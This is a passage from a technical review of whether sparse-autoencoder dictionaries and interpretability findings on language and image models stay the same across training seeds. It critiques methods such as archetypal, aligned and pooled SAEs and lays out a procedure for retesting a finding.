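The term $\Lambda$ is used in a relaxed version that lets each direction move a short distance from the weighted average. Fel and colleagues reported that dictionaries trained this way were more stable across runs and attributed this to the constraint.

Brzozowski and Chung found a simpler explanation in how training starts. The implementation sets $W$ to the identity matrix, so each latent begins at one cluster centre, and every run uses the same centres. Two runs therefore have identical decoders before the first training step. Fel and colleagues varied the data order and the encoder's initial weights between runs, whereas Paulo and Belrose, and Song and colleagues, varied the initial weights and fixed the data order. The archetypal dictionaries therefore never had to converge from different starting decoders, which ordinary SAEs had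 failed to do.

Brzozowski and Chung tested whether the constraint makes runs converge by training pairs of TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k=20$ on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Every 100 steps, they measured the distance between the two dictionaries, defined as 1 minus the cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the other run, averaged over all latents. Ordinary TopK runs began with unrelated dictionaries and were about 0.17 apart after 50 million tokens. Archetypal runs with the usual initialization stayed at zero. When each archetypal run had its own random $W$ and $\Lambda$, the runs began 0.88 apart, about as far as random directions would be, and were still 0.35 apart at the end, so the constraint slowed convergence in this setting.

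The archetypal runs were still converging, so longer training might have closed the gap. Random mixtures of thousands of cluster centres may also be a poor starting point, because averaging many centres cancels most of what distinguishes them. But neither possibility is evidence for the original claim that the constraint produces agreement.

In a second experiment, an ordinary TopK SAE started from the same initialization as the archetypal SAE. The experiment used the settings from Fel and colleagues' published example, first on activations from DINOv2 (an image model) for pictures of rabbits, then on Pythia-160M. Distances are computed with Hungarian matching, and lower values mean more similar dictionaries.

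| SAE and starting point | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Explained variance, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary TopK, cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE that started from the cluster centres agreed better across runs than the archetypal SAE, and it reconstructed better too. The shared start is enough to produce the agreement, and the constraint reduces it somewhat. On Pythia, the archetypal SAE gained only 0.03 in agreement over a random start and lost 18 percentage points of explained variance. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried archetypal SAEs on text activations and couldn't get competitive reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one class of images and one layer of one small language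 model, with no sweep over settings, but the ordinary SAE's better agreement would be hard to explain if the constraint were responsible.

They also criticise the metric because activations often have a large average, which every cluster centre inherits, so the centres all point in roughly the same direction from the origin. Suppose each centre is the sum of a shared offset with squared length 0.57 and a part of its own with squared length 1, and all these parts are perpendicular. Any two centres then have a cosine of $0.57/1.57=0.36$ even though they have nothing else in common. On Pythia, the average cosine between centres was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. The paper by Fel and colleagues describes a preprocessing step that would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. It's unclear how much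 the offset raised the published scores, because a higher cosine between unrelated centres doesn't translate directly into a higher cosine between matched ones. The table above uses centred activations, so the offset can't explain its results.

Starting every run from the same cluster centres, which are computed from the data, would probably let a team reuse many of its explanations from one run to the next. That would save labour, but the agreement wouldn't be a reason to trust the dictionaries, because it would appear even if the centres described the model badly. A better test would recompute the centres for each run from a fresh sample of activations, with a new seed for k-means.

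### Fixing the angle between encoder and decoder

Brzozowski and Chung propose a remedy of their own, aligned training. It forces every latent's alignment score, the inner product of its encoder row and decoder column, to equal 1 throughout training. For latent $i$ with decoder column $d_i$, the optimiser adjusts a free vector $z_i$, and the SAE computes the encoder row from it:

$$e_i=z_i+\alpha_i d_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{1-\langle z_i,d_i\rangle}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}$$

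With $d_i=(0.6,0.8)$ and $z_i=(1,0)$, the inner product is 0.6, so $\alpha_i=0.4$ and the encoder row becomes $(1.24,0.32)$. Its inner product with $d_i$ is $0.744+0.256=1$. The encoder row can still point in a different direction from the decoder column, unlike in weight tying, where the two are identical. In the tests by Brzozowski and Chung, weight tying reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction worse, while aligned training improved both.

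Aligned training adds almost no overhead. The constraint removes one free parameter per latent and adds no settings to tune, and a run on 50 million tokens takes about 13 minutes on one Nvidia H100. Aligned training did slightly worse than standard training on a benchmark that tests whether deleting a few latents can remove an unwanted association, such as a profession classifier's reliance on gender. This drawback appeared on Gemma 2 2B when about 110 or fewer latents were active per token.

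Brzozowski and Chung's evidence on seeds is a plot of the distance between two runs during training, for TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents and $k=20$ on Gemma 2 2B. Aligned runs were closer to each other than unaligned runs from early on, and the difference grew. This agreement isn't built into the method as it was for archetypal SAEs, because any decoder can satisfy the constraint, including two unrelated random ones. The runs therefore have to converge during training. They don't say whether the two runs also saw the data in different orders.

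Dead latents are a bigger reason to doubt the gain from aligned training. About 20% of latents died in the standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, and almost none did with aligned training. A dead latent gets little or no training, so it probably stays close to its random starting direction and has a best match in the other run of around 0.15. If a fifth of the latents were like this and the rest had an average best match of 0.8, raising the dead ones to 0.8 would increase the overall average by $0.2\times(0.8-0.15)=0.13$ without changing the live ones. Comparing only the latents that were alive in both kinds of SAE would show how much of the gain remains without this effect.

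### Penalising large weights

Weight regularisation adds the size of the SAE's own weights to the loss. For their TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook used

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda_w\big(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert^2+\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2\big)$$

They also kept every decoder column at length one, which makes the decoder term of the penalty constant, so the penalty shrinks only the encoder rows. A latent survives if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than its encoder row adds to the penalty. With $\lambda_w=10^{-4}$ and $k=40$, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents were alive at the end.

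The share of live latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, partly because the dictionary was much smaller. Two percent of 16,384 is about 330 latents and 35% of 1,699 is about 600, so the number of recurring latents roughly doubled or rose somewhat more. The share of latents with a decoder match above 0.7, a looser measure, rose from just under 10% to about 50%. If this share also covers only live latents, the number with a match may have halved, from about 1,600 to about 850.

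A smaller dictionary could still be better. Unstable latents on GPT-2 contribute little to reconstruction, so a penalty that removes weak latents should remove unstable ones first. But you could also get a smaller dictionary by setting a smaller width before training. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 latents would learn much the same thing as the penalised one, but they didn't train one. Until someone does, the penalty is best regarded as a way of choosing the width automatically.

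They cite one other study as support. Martin-Linares and Ling retrained an SAE repeatedly, each time keeping only the latents that mattered most to the language model's predictions, and ended with a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000. But each round started with the encoder directions kept from the previous round and held them frozen, which partly explains why the core persisted.

The penalty's effect also depends on other training choices. On images of handwritten digits, adding the penalty raised the share of live latents that recurred from 1.7% to 22.5% when each encoder row was initialized to equal its decoder column and the decoder columns had length one. Without those two choices, the penalty raised the share from zero to 2.9%.

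Jedryszek and Crook also report that the penalty roughly doubled how often steering worked, from 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) to 72 of 555 (13.0%). They attempted steering only with latents that had a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE had none. If steering had failed with all 115, the rate would be 72 of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be due to chance.

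Their three seeds presumably gave each run its own initial weights, but they don't say whether the data order changed too. The baseline is also far below the 64% stable share that Lim and colleagues found for TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, so the method may help less when the SAE is already well trained.

### Training two SAEs side by side

Mutual feature regularisation trains two SAEs at the same time, with a penalty that pushes their latents towards each other. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, reasoning that a feature found by both SAEs is more likely to be real. Training two SAEs takes twice as much compute as training one.

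The runs in this method aren't independent. Their agreement is part of the loss, so a high score shows that the optimisation worked, not that independent runs would agree. Song and colleagues similarly object that the penalty reduces the disagreement without addressing its cause. Testing the method requires training two separate pairs, four SAEs in all, and comparing an SAE from one pair with an SAE from the other.

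Synthetic data allow another check because the true features are known. Marks and colleagues generated activations from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with 36 active at a time, and gave their SAEs exactly 512 latents and $k=36$. This is a fair test of whether training two SAEs to agree leads them to the true features or to a shared mistake. But it is also the easiest possible case, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active at a time.

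### Ordered latents and reweighted errors

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* uses nested dropout to break ties between equally good dictionaries. Nested dropout cuts off the list of latents at a random point during training, so the SAE has to reconstruct each activation from the latents before the cut. Earlier latents therefore have to be useful without the later ones. The method is a stricter version of the Matryoshka SAE, which trains a few nested dictionaries of increasing size so that general latents, such as one for punctuation marks, come before specific ones, such as one for commas.

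Ordering the latents can help runs agree by changing which directions are best. Fixing their numbering doesn't help, because matching already takes care of that. Suppose the activations spread over a plane, with variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and an SAE has two latents that can both be active and can take negative values. Any two different directions in the plane reconstruct everything, so two runs have no reason to agree. If training sometimes drops the second latent, the direction of the first one matters. Alone, a first latent along the long axis leaves $1/5$ of the variance unexplained, while one at 45 degrees leaves half. The best first latent therefore lies along the long axis, and the second must then lie along the short one.

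Ordering the latents works only if the data vary more along some directions than others. If the variance is 2.5 along both axes, the first latent leaves half of it unexplained whichever direction it takes, so runs can disagree as much as they did without ordering. Ordering should therefore resolve some of the ambiguity in a crowded subspace, but none in perfectly symmetrical cases.

The paper proves that ordering recovers the right latents in a special case and reports better consistency on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. HierarchicalTopK, which also requires part of a code to reconstruct well without the rest, gives some independent support. Gerasimov and colleagues found it more stable than TopK, though it explained slightly less variance. Those runs had different initial weights but the same data order. Nested dropout also chooses the position of each cut at random, and a strict test would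 draw these positions separately for each run.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried changing the reconstruction error instead. Unstable latents seem to lie in directions that contribute little to the ordinary squared error, so they gave those directions more weight. If $r$ is the reconstruction error on a token and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, their loss is

$$r^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r$$

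Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the ordinary squared error, and $\alpha=1$ weights errors in low-variance directions far more heavily than equal errors in high-variance directions. Raising $\alpha$ could reduce the unstable share, but it substantially lowered explained variance.

### Training on text the model wrote

*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) changes only the SAE's training data. It assumes that ordinary web text partly falls outside what a given language model has learned to represent, and that an SAE wastes latents on the mismatch. It therefore trains the SAE on text that the model itself generates. This also suits models such as Llama, whose developers don't disclose the pretraining data. The method requires generating a new dataset, which was 100 million tokens for most of the models.

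Cho and colleagues trained SAEs from two sets of initial weights, kept everything else constant, and counted the latents shared at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. They report that training on model-generated text improves agreement between seeds. This agreement can't come from shared initial weights, since those differed.

SAEs trained on text sampled from a model may agree more across seeds only because that text is less varied than web text, with fewer rare topics and odd formats. Two runs agree more easily on a narrower set of patterns, as they might on a corpus of children's stories, but seeing less variety doesn't make an SAE more faithful to the model. Comparing with SAEs trained on web text trimmed to be equally repetitive could test this explanation.

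Generated text also allows a stricter replication. Each run could generate its own 100 million tokens, so the two SAEs would differ in both initial weights and training data, as they would if an outsider repeated the method. The data would still come from the same source.

### Averaging several runs

Everything so far aims to make a single run more repeatable. The alternative is to accept that runs differ and train several. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) describes the simplest version, naive bagging, which trains $J$ SAEs from different initial weights and averages their reconstructions:

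$$\hat x=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat x^{(j)}$$

Classical bagging would also give each SAE its own random resample of the data. Gadgil and colleagues leave this out because storing resamples of a billion activations is impractical and they want to isolate the effect of the initial weights.

In the circle example, the dictionaries from runs A and B differ by a 60-degree rotation. For an input at 50 degrees, run A's squared error is 0.587 and run B's is 0.030. Averaging the two reconstructions gives an error of 0.121, which is worse than run B's but much better than the 0.309 expected from picking a run at random.

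Averaging the outputs of SAEs trained with different seeds improves the reconstruction, but it doesn't make the dictionary more repeatable, because the ensemble keeps every latent from every run. Eight GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k=64$ amount to one SAE with 131,072 latents, 512 of them active on each token. GPT-2's activations have only 768 dimensions, so that code is barely sparse.

An ensemble can also look more stable than it is, because combining more runs gives each latent more candidates to match. If a latent has a 5% chance of reappearing in any one new run, the chance that at least one of eight new runs contains it is $1-0.95^8$, or about 34%. Any comparison between ensembles therefore needs a baseline of the same total size.

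### Pooling the latents that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues went further and discarded most of the latents their runs found. They went through the latents of their GPT-2 SAEs one at a time, adding each to a pool unless the pool already contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They then estimated how likely each pooled latent was to reappear across the source runs. They used the 16,384 latents most likely to reappear to initialize a new SAE, which they trained briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

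Four source runs were enough for most of the selected latents to have high reappearance probabilities. The unstable share fell further with pools made from 10 and 96 runs. Using four runs takes roughly four times the compute of training a single SAE. The final training adds almost nothing, since its 2 million tokens are 0.2% of the billion used for each source run.

After tuning, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and did about as well on a standard set of benchmarks. Its explanation score was higher (0.850 against 0.818), but it scored slightly lower on two tests of how cleanly deleting latents removes a concept (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107). A dictionary built from the least probable latents did worse than one trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens.

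A dictionary sampled evenly from the whole pool explained nearly as much variance as the selected one, so the main benefit of selection is stability. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude only that combining runs can avoid the trade-off between stability and reconstruction, not that a single run can.

A stable dictionary here has few latents that almost never recur, which is a weaker property than every latent recurring in almost every run. In the example shown, the selected latents had reappearance probabilities of about 0.3 or higher before tuning, and tuning lowered some of them.

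Pooling combines runs that started from different initial weights, so a shared initialization can't explain why a latent recurs among them. This is an advantage over archetypal SAEs. However, the runs all saw the same data in the same order, so pooling will also keep a latent that every run learned from some oddity of that sample.

Estimates from the source runs also overstate the stability of a small pool, because choosing the latents with the highest estimates favours those that reappeared by luck. With four source runs, a latent has only three other runs in which to reappear. A latent with a 0.5 probability of reappearing in any one run will reappear in all three one time in eight, and will then look perfectly stable. Runs not used to build the pool would give an unbiased estimate.

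Testing whether pooling gives a repeatable dictionary also requires building it at least twice. The 96 runs divide into 24 groups of four, and each group could produce its own pooled SAE. Matching latents across these SAEs would show whether two teams following the same recipe would get the same latents. Gerasimov and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would need no new source runs.

### Which gains survive

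The claim that archetypal SAEs agree better across seeds fails, because an ordinary SAE with the same initialisation does better. Agreement between two jointly trained SAEs is not evidence of agreement across seeds unless SAEs from different pairs also agree. Weight regularisation probably does improve agreement between runs with different initialisations, but much of the gain comes from shrinking the dictionary.

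Pooling has the best evidence, since it draws on many separate starting points and loses little reconstruction quality, but it takes more compute. ReLU-L1 and HierarchicalTopK SAEs are also more stable than TopK SAEs when the starting points differ, but they reconstruct less accurately. Aligned training may offer the best tradeoff, since it adds no compute, loses no reconstruction quality, and requires its runs to converge on their own. However, its evidence consists of a few curves and doesn't account for the dead latents.

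Data order is the larger gap in the testing. Fel and colleagues varied it but gave every decoder the same initialization, while Gerasimov and colleagues varied the initialization but kept the data order fixed. Braun and colleagues used a seed that set both the initial weights and the training samples, and found their results robust to it, but they were studying ReLU SAEs, not a method for making runs agree. So none of these methods has yet been tested on two runs that differ in everything a second team would do differently.

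To test whether aligned training makes SAEs from different seeds converge, one could train six ordinary and six aligned SAEs, each with its own initial weights and data order, and measure the distance between runs throughout training, using only live latents. At 13 minutes a run, the training would take under three hours on one H100.

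## How to test whether a finding survives a new dictionary

Retraining an SAE with a new seed threatens some findings much more than others, depending on what the dictionary must contain for the finding to hold.

| Finding | Example | What the new dictionary needs |
|---|---|---|
| A named latent exists | One latent responds to Supreme Court citations | A latent that responds to the same text |
| A latent has an effect | Removing one latent makes the model worse at verb agreement | A latent whose removal changes the output in the same way |
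| A circuit runs through certain latents | A latent for plural nouns feeds a latent for plural verbs a layer later | Counterparts for all the latents, with similar links between them |
| A method scores well on average | SAEs of one type explain 89% of the variance | A similar average, from any latents |

### Averages barely move

Average scores change least when an SAE is retrained. For *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on layer 6 of the image model DINOv2. All five left between 10.4% and 10.5% of the variance unexplained, with 552 to 554 latents active on the average token. But removing a latent from one SAE and removing its match from another had nearly the same effect on the model's output in only 12% of pairs.

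Jedryszek and Crook measured the average absolute cosine between decoder columns within a single dictionary. On Pythia-70M, this average had a standard deviation of at most 0.0002 across three seeds, although fewer than 2% of the unpenalised latents recurred. Benchmark scores were similarly steady when Ghosh and colleagues changed the amount of training data.

*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the effects of latents can be stable even when the latents are not. It studied small networks trained to solve six differential equations, such as the heat equation, with three networks per equation and three SAEs per network. Each SAE had 512 latents and was trained on a layer of 128 units. Matched latents from two SAEs on the same network had an average cosine similarity of 0.353, and only 1.5% of pairs were above 0.7. A latent's best match among 512 random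 directions in 128 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.27, so these dictionaries matched only slightly better than chance.

When Patil and colleagues removed one latent's contribution, the network's solution changed mainly in one part of the equation's domain in space and time. On average, 80% of the change fell within 32% of the domain, compared with 59% when they removed a principal component instead. They conclude that this localisation is a property of the network, not of any particular SAE.

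The experiment compared seeds of the physics network but ran the interventions with only the first SAE for each one, so it didn't isolate the effect of the SAE's seed. The paper reports a standard deviation across network seeds below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. Those spreads may include differences between physical quantities as well as between seeds.

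Localisation is also nearly built into the method. The SAE reads the last hidden layer, which a linear map $W_{\text{out}}$ turns into the solution. Removing latent $k$, with activation $z_k$ and decoder column $d_k$, therefore changes the solution at position $x$ and time $t$ by

$$\Delta u(x,t)=z_k(x,t)\,W_{\text{out}}d_k$$

The factor $W_{\text{out}}d_k$ is the same everywhere, so the change is largest where the latent is most active. The sparsity penalty keeps most latents inactive at most points, so almost any SAE would produce localised changes. Consistent with this, in the control experiment, latents chosen because they tracked a physical quantity were on average slightly less localised than other latents of similar strength. A new seed would probably reproduce the localisation, but that would be stronger evidence about SAEs than about the physics network.

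### Removing a latent and removing its match

Li tested whether the effect of removing a latent carries over to another seed. The experiment used DINOv2 and SigLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, in three settings with five SAEs each. The seed set both the initial weights and the order of the training data. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and used Hungarian matching on decoder cosine similarity to pair each one with a latent in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

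For each pair, Li removed the first latent's contribution from the layer, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in its output, $\delta$. Doing the same with the match gave $\delta'$. The output error compares the two over 500 images that Li had not used for training:

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. If the two changes are equally large, this means the angle between them is at most 29 degrees.

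| Setting | Both cosines above 0.7 | Same effect on the output | Sampled latents with the same effect in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 latents | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 latents | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 latents | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with cosines that high failed, including 41% of those at DINOv2 layer 6. The passes were not due to chance, since none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among the sampled latents, and no latent passed with a partner from an SAE whose decoder directions stayed random.

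A little algebra shows why a cosine of 0.7 isn't enough. At the layer where the SAE sits, the same error for a pair of latents is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. The best possible value of $r$ is $c\rho$, which leaves an error of $1-c^2\rho^2$. To get this down to 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.866. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore fails at this layer even if the two latents are always active in perfect proportion. The usual cutoff for a match is too loose for claims about effects.

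Later layers can change the result, but not often. With a cutoff of 0.25, the error at the SAE's own layer gave the wrong prediction for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the two cosines was wrong for 57 to 86 pairs, even after Li fitted its cutoffs (0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder) on a separate setting.

The layer error also takes far less compute than the output error. At DINOv2 layer 6, it added 0.010 seconds per pair, while running the later layers added 1.081 seconds. For all 2,560 pairs, that is 26 seconds compared with 46 minutes. But the layer error can be a misleading guide to the output error. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on a new set of images.

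Whether the effect carries over seems to depend much more on the latent than on the second seed. At DINOv2 layer 6, the 50 latents that passed in all four other SAEs account for 200 of the 304 passing pairs. In the other two settings, such latents account for about 80% of the passing pairs. One extra run is therefore quite informative about what further runs would find.

A latent's label can match across two SAEs even when its effect doesn't. Li used human annotations of the images to name each latent after the type of object on which it was most active. More than nine in ten latents got no name, which left too few to measure a rate. But of the 30 named pairs that failed the output test, 29 had the same name in both SAEs.

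These SAEs use an L1 penalty and were trained on activations from image models, and some are barely sparse, so the percentages may not apply to TopK SAEs on language models. The percentages also depend on the tolerance. At DINOv2 layer 6, 7.5% of pairs pass with a tolerance of 0.1 and 16.3% pass with a tolerance of 0.5.

### Circuits and transcoders

A circuit should be harder to reproduce than a single effect, because several latents must all have matches in the new dictionary. If each of five latents had an independent 75% chance of a match, all five would match only 24% of the time. There seems to be little published work on whether circuits survive retraining.

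Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, ran one direct test. An attribution graph records how strongly each latent at one layer affects each latent at a later layer. If $D$ is the decoder at the first layer, $E$ the encoder at the second, and $J$ the derivative of the model's computation between them, the graph is the matrix

$$W=EJD$$

Let A and B be runs with different seeds. If each decoder column of A is a linear combination of B's decoder columns ($D_A=D_BM$), and each encoder row of A is a linear combination of B's encoder rows ($E_A=NE_B$), then $W_A=NW_BM$. B's graph, $M$ and $N$ together determine A's graph exactly, without any one-to-one matching of features. On real SAEs, the combinations only approximate A's columns and rows. Li scored the predicted graph with a measure like explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than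 predicting an empty graph.

The SAEs were trained with six seeds on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, each with 16,384 latents and $k=32$. Matching latents one-to-one scored 0.22 on the whole graph, while using sparse combinations of latents scored 0.57. Only 20% of decoder columns could be fitted with a single matching latent, so a circuit drawn latent by latent would usually look different in another run, even where the two graphs contain much of the same information.

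Published graphs normally show only the latents that are active on a given input, which lowers agreement between dictionaries. Combinations of B's latents recovered 0.85 of the graph between A's active latents when all of B's latents were available, but only 0.47 when limited to B's active latents. Adding back the tenth of B's inactive latents closest to the top-32 cutoff recovered 73% of the difference, while adding a random tenth recovered 11%. A link in a circuit can therefore disappear in a second run because a latent fell just below the cutoff, so a retest should also include the latents that narrowly missed it.

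Li also trained two runs with the same initial weights and different data orders. Restricting the graph to active latents lowered the score by 0.34 for this pair, compared with 0.38 between seeds. This is only one pair, but it suggests that data order matters for graphs even when the initial weights are the same.

Many circuit studies use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, so their latents can stand in for the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Google's Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed for the initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if the other run had a latent with encoder and decoder cosine similarities to it above 0.7.

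| Width | Shared latents | Share of the dictionary | Shared latents that also match a single neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

Making the dictionary about 32 times wider only slightly more than doubled the number of latents shared between the two runs. At every width except the largest, most of the shared latents were close copies of individual MLP neurons. These neurons belong to the language model and are the same for every run, which probably explains why the latents recur. About 90% of the latents that matched a neuron also had a match in the other run, compared with about 9% of the remaining latents at the smallest width and 1% at the largest.

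The late layers of a circuit may therefore survive retraining better than the early ones. In the last third of the layers, latents that match neurons made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder tested except one (about 38%), compared with a third or less in early layers. This is an inference about circuits, because Shabalin and Piotrowski compared dictionaries across seeds but didn't rebuild the graphs from the second run.

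Short training may also explain some of the missing matches. In TopK transcoders with 262,000 latents, trained for 15,000 steps, the latents that don't match neurons still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random initial encoder rows. Longer training might produce more matches.

### Retesting one finding

Suppose a researcher finds a latent that is active on plural subjects. Removing it lowers the model's preference for the plural verb over the singular one by an average of 0.80 on 500 held-out sentences. The preference is the plural verb's logit minus the singular verb's, where logits are the scores that the model turns into probabilities. She wants to know whether the finding depends on her SAE's seed.

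1. **Fix the criterion.** Before training anything, she decides what would count as the same finding. Here a new run passes if the output error, computed from the change in preference on each sentence, is at most 0.25. The finding survives if at least four of five new runs pass. She should also check that the test agrees with itself when she splits the sentences in half. For Li's output test, the two halves gave the same verdict on about 99% of pairs.
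2. **Retrain.** She trains five SAEs with the same settings, each with its own initial weights and data order. She checks that their explained variance and L0 are close to the original's, so that a failed match can't be blamed on a bad run.
3. **Match.** In each new SAE she picks the latent with the highest decoder cosine to the original. If she chooses by activations or by layer error instead, she needs different sentences from the ones she will score.
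4. **Rerun the intervention.** Each new SAE computes its own activations, and she subtracts the matched latent's contribution from the model's real activation vector. Running the model on the SAE's reconstruction would mix in the reconstruction error. She repeats the test with randomly chosen latents as a control.
5. **Report every run.** The table shows invented results.

| New run | Decoder cosine | Fall in verb preference | Output error | Passes |
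|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.04 | yes |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.09 | yes |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.15 | yes |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.44 | no |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.97 | no |

Three of the five runs pass, so by her rule the finding about this latent didn't survive. If she had chosen the rule after seeing the results, she could have picked one that the finding passed, because four runs have a decoder cosine above 0.7, and in four the preference falls by at least half as much as in the original.

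She should report the range of effects (0.03 to 0.83) as well as the average (0.54), since the average describes none of the runs well. Five runs are also too few to give a good estimate of how often the finding would recur. With three passes out of five, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is 15–95%. Twelve passes out of twenty would narrow it to 36–81%.

### When a latent has no partner

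In run 5, no latent resembles the original. Combining several of the new latents into a substitute rarely works. Li tried adding up to eight latents, one at a time, and also fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs without high cosines, and the weighted sum passed the output test for at most 11 of them.

The circle example, with three latents per run and one active at a time, shows one way that individual latents can differ between runs while their span stays the same. The latent at 0 degrees in run A is active on inputs between −60 and 60 degrees. The latent at 60 degrees in run B is active between 0 and 120, so run A's latent is off for half of that range. No fixed weighting of run B's latents can correct this mismatch. But both runs span the same plane, so removing that plane has the same effect whichever run you take it from.

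The fallback is therefore to compare groups of latents instead of single latents. The researcher could collect the latents that tend to be active together with the original one, find the three-dimensional subspace they span, and remove it from the activations. Suppose this lowers the verb preference by 1.10. She applies the same grouping rule in each new run, starting from the latents most active on plural subjects, and gets reductions of 1.02, 1.07, 1.12, 0.98 and 1.05. She can still conclude that the model keeps the subject's number in a small subspace that every run recovers, but not that it has a single unit for plural subjects.

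A researcher who removes a subspace spanned by a group of latents has to build that subspace separately from each new dictionary. Reusing the original subspace would give the same result every time, so it wouldn't test whether the finding survives. The researcher also needs a control that removes random groups of equally active latents spanning the same number of dimensions, because removing more of the activation usually does more damage.

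The evidence for this fallback is still limited. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered a small shared subspace only in synthetic data, so a group of three or four latents in a language model may not have a counterpart in the next run.

### Whether a finding has to recur

Researchers disagree about whether this testing is necessary. Paulo and Belrose see finding features as looking for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can themselves be divided further. On that view, two runs can divide the space differently and both be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski hold that a feature should recur across seeds to count as "real".

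A claim about an effect doesn't require recurrence. An intervention acts on the language model, so if removing a direction changes which verb the model prefers, that remains true even if no other SAE learns the direction. Anyone with the original weights can repeat the experiment. In the example, the fall of 0.80 is still a fact about the model, but the claim that training an SAE reliably picks out this latent failed.

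A latent used as a detector doesn't need to survive a new dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found a transcoder latent that was active on the right phrase for 75.6% of them, but they almost never found a single neuron that was. Someone searching for those phrases can check the latents on new text. They are unsure how far the model really represents such features.

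Whether a latent recurs across seeds matters for claims about what the model contains, such as the claim that it represents plural subjects as a separate unit. A researcher who browses 16,384 latents will find some that look meaningful by chance. Testing on held-out data can rule out an effect that isn't there, but it can't show whether the latent matches a separate unit in the model or is only one of many possible ways to describe the model.

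Different runs can also share a mistake, so a more direct check is to compare the dictionary with the computation it is meant to describe. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how closely the transcoder's response to small changes in its input matched the MLP's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The full transcoder scored about 0.3. The latents that match neurons scored the same on their own, and all the other latents together scored about 0.05. This check requires only the language model, some text and one transcoder.

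## What can be checked with final weights alone

Anyone who has an SAE's final weights and the language model whose activations it reads can repeat many of the measurements its makers reported and make new ones. But these checks cover only one finished dictionary, and several important questions about it depend on training runs its makers didn't publish.

### Checks that need only the weights and the model

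Average scores are the easiest to check, including how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page on a website for browsing latents, lists such scores for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The model's loss is 2.94 normally, 3.05 with the reconstructions, and 12.44 with the activations ablated. The score is the share of the damage from ablation that the SAE avoids:

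$$\frac{12.44-3.05}{12.44-2.94}=0.988$$

The page rounds this to 0.99, but most SAEs will look good against a baseline loss of 12.44. That is about the loss of a model that guesses evenly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens, since $\ln 256{,}000=12.45$. The rise of 0.11 in loss is easier to interpret. It raises the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, from 19 to 21.

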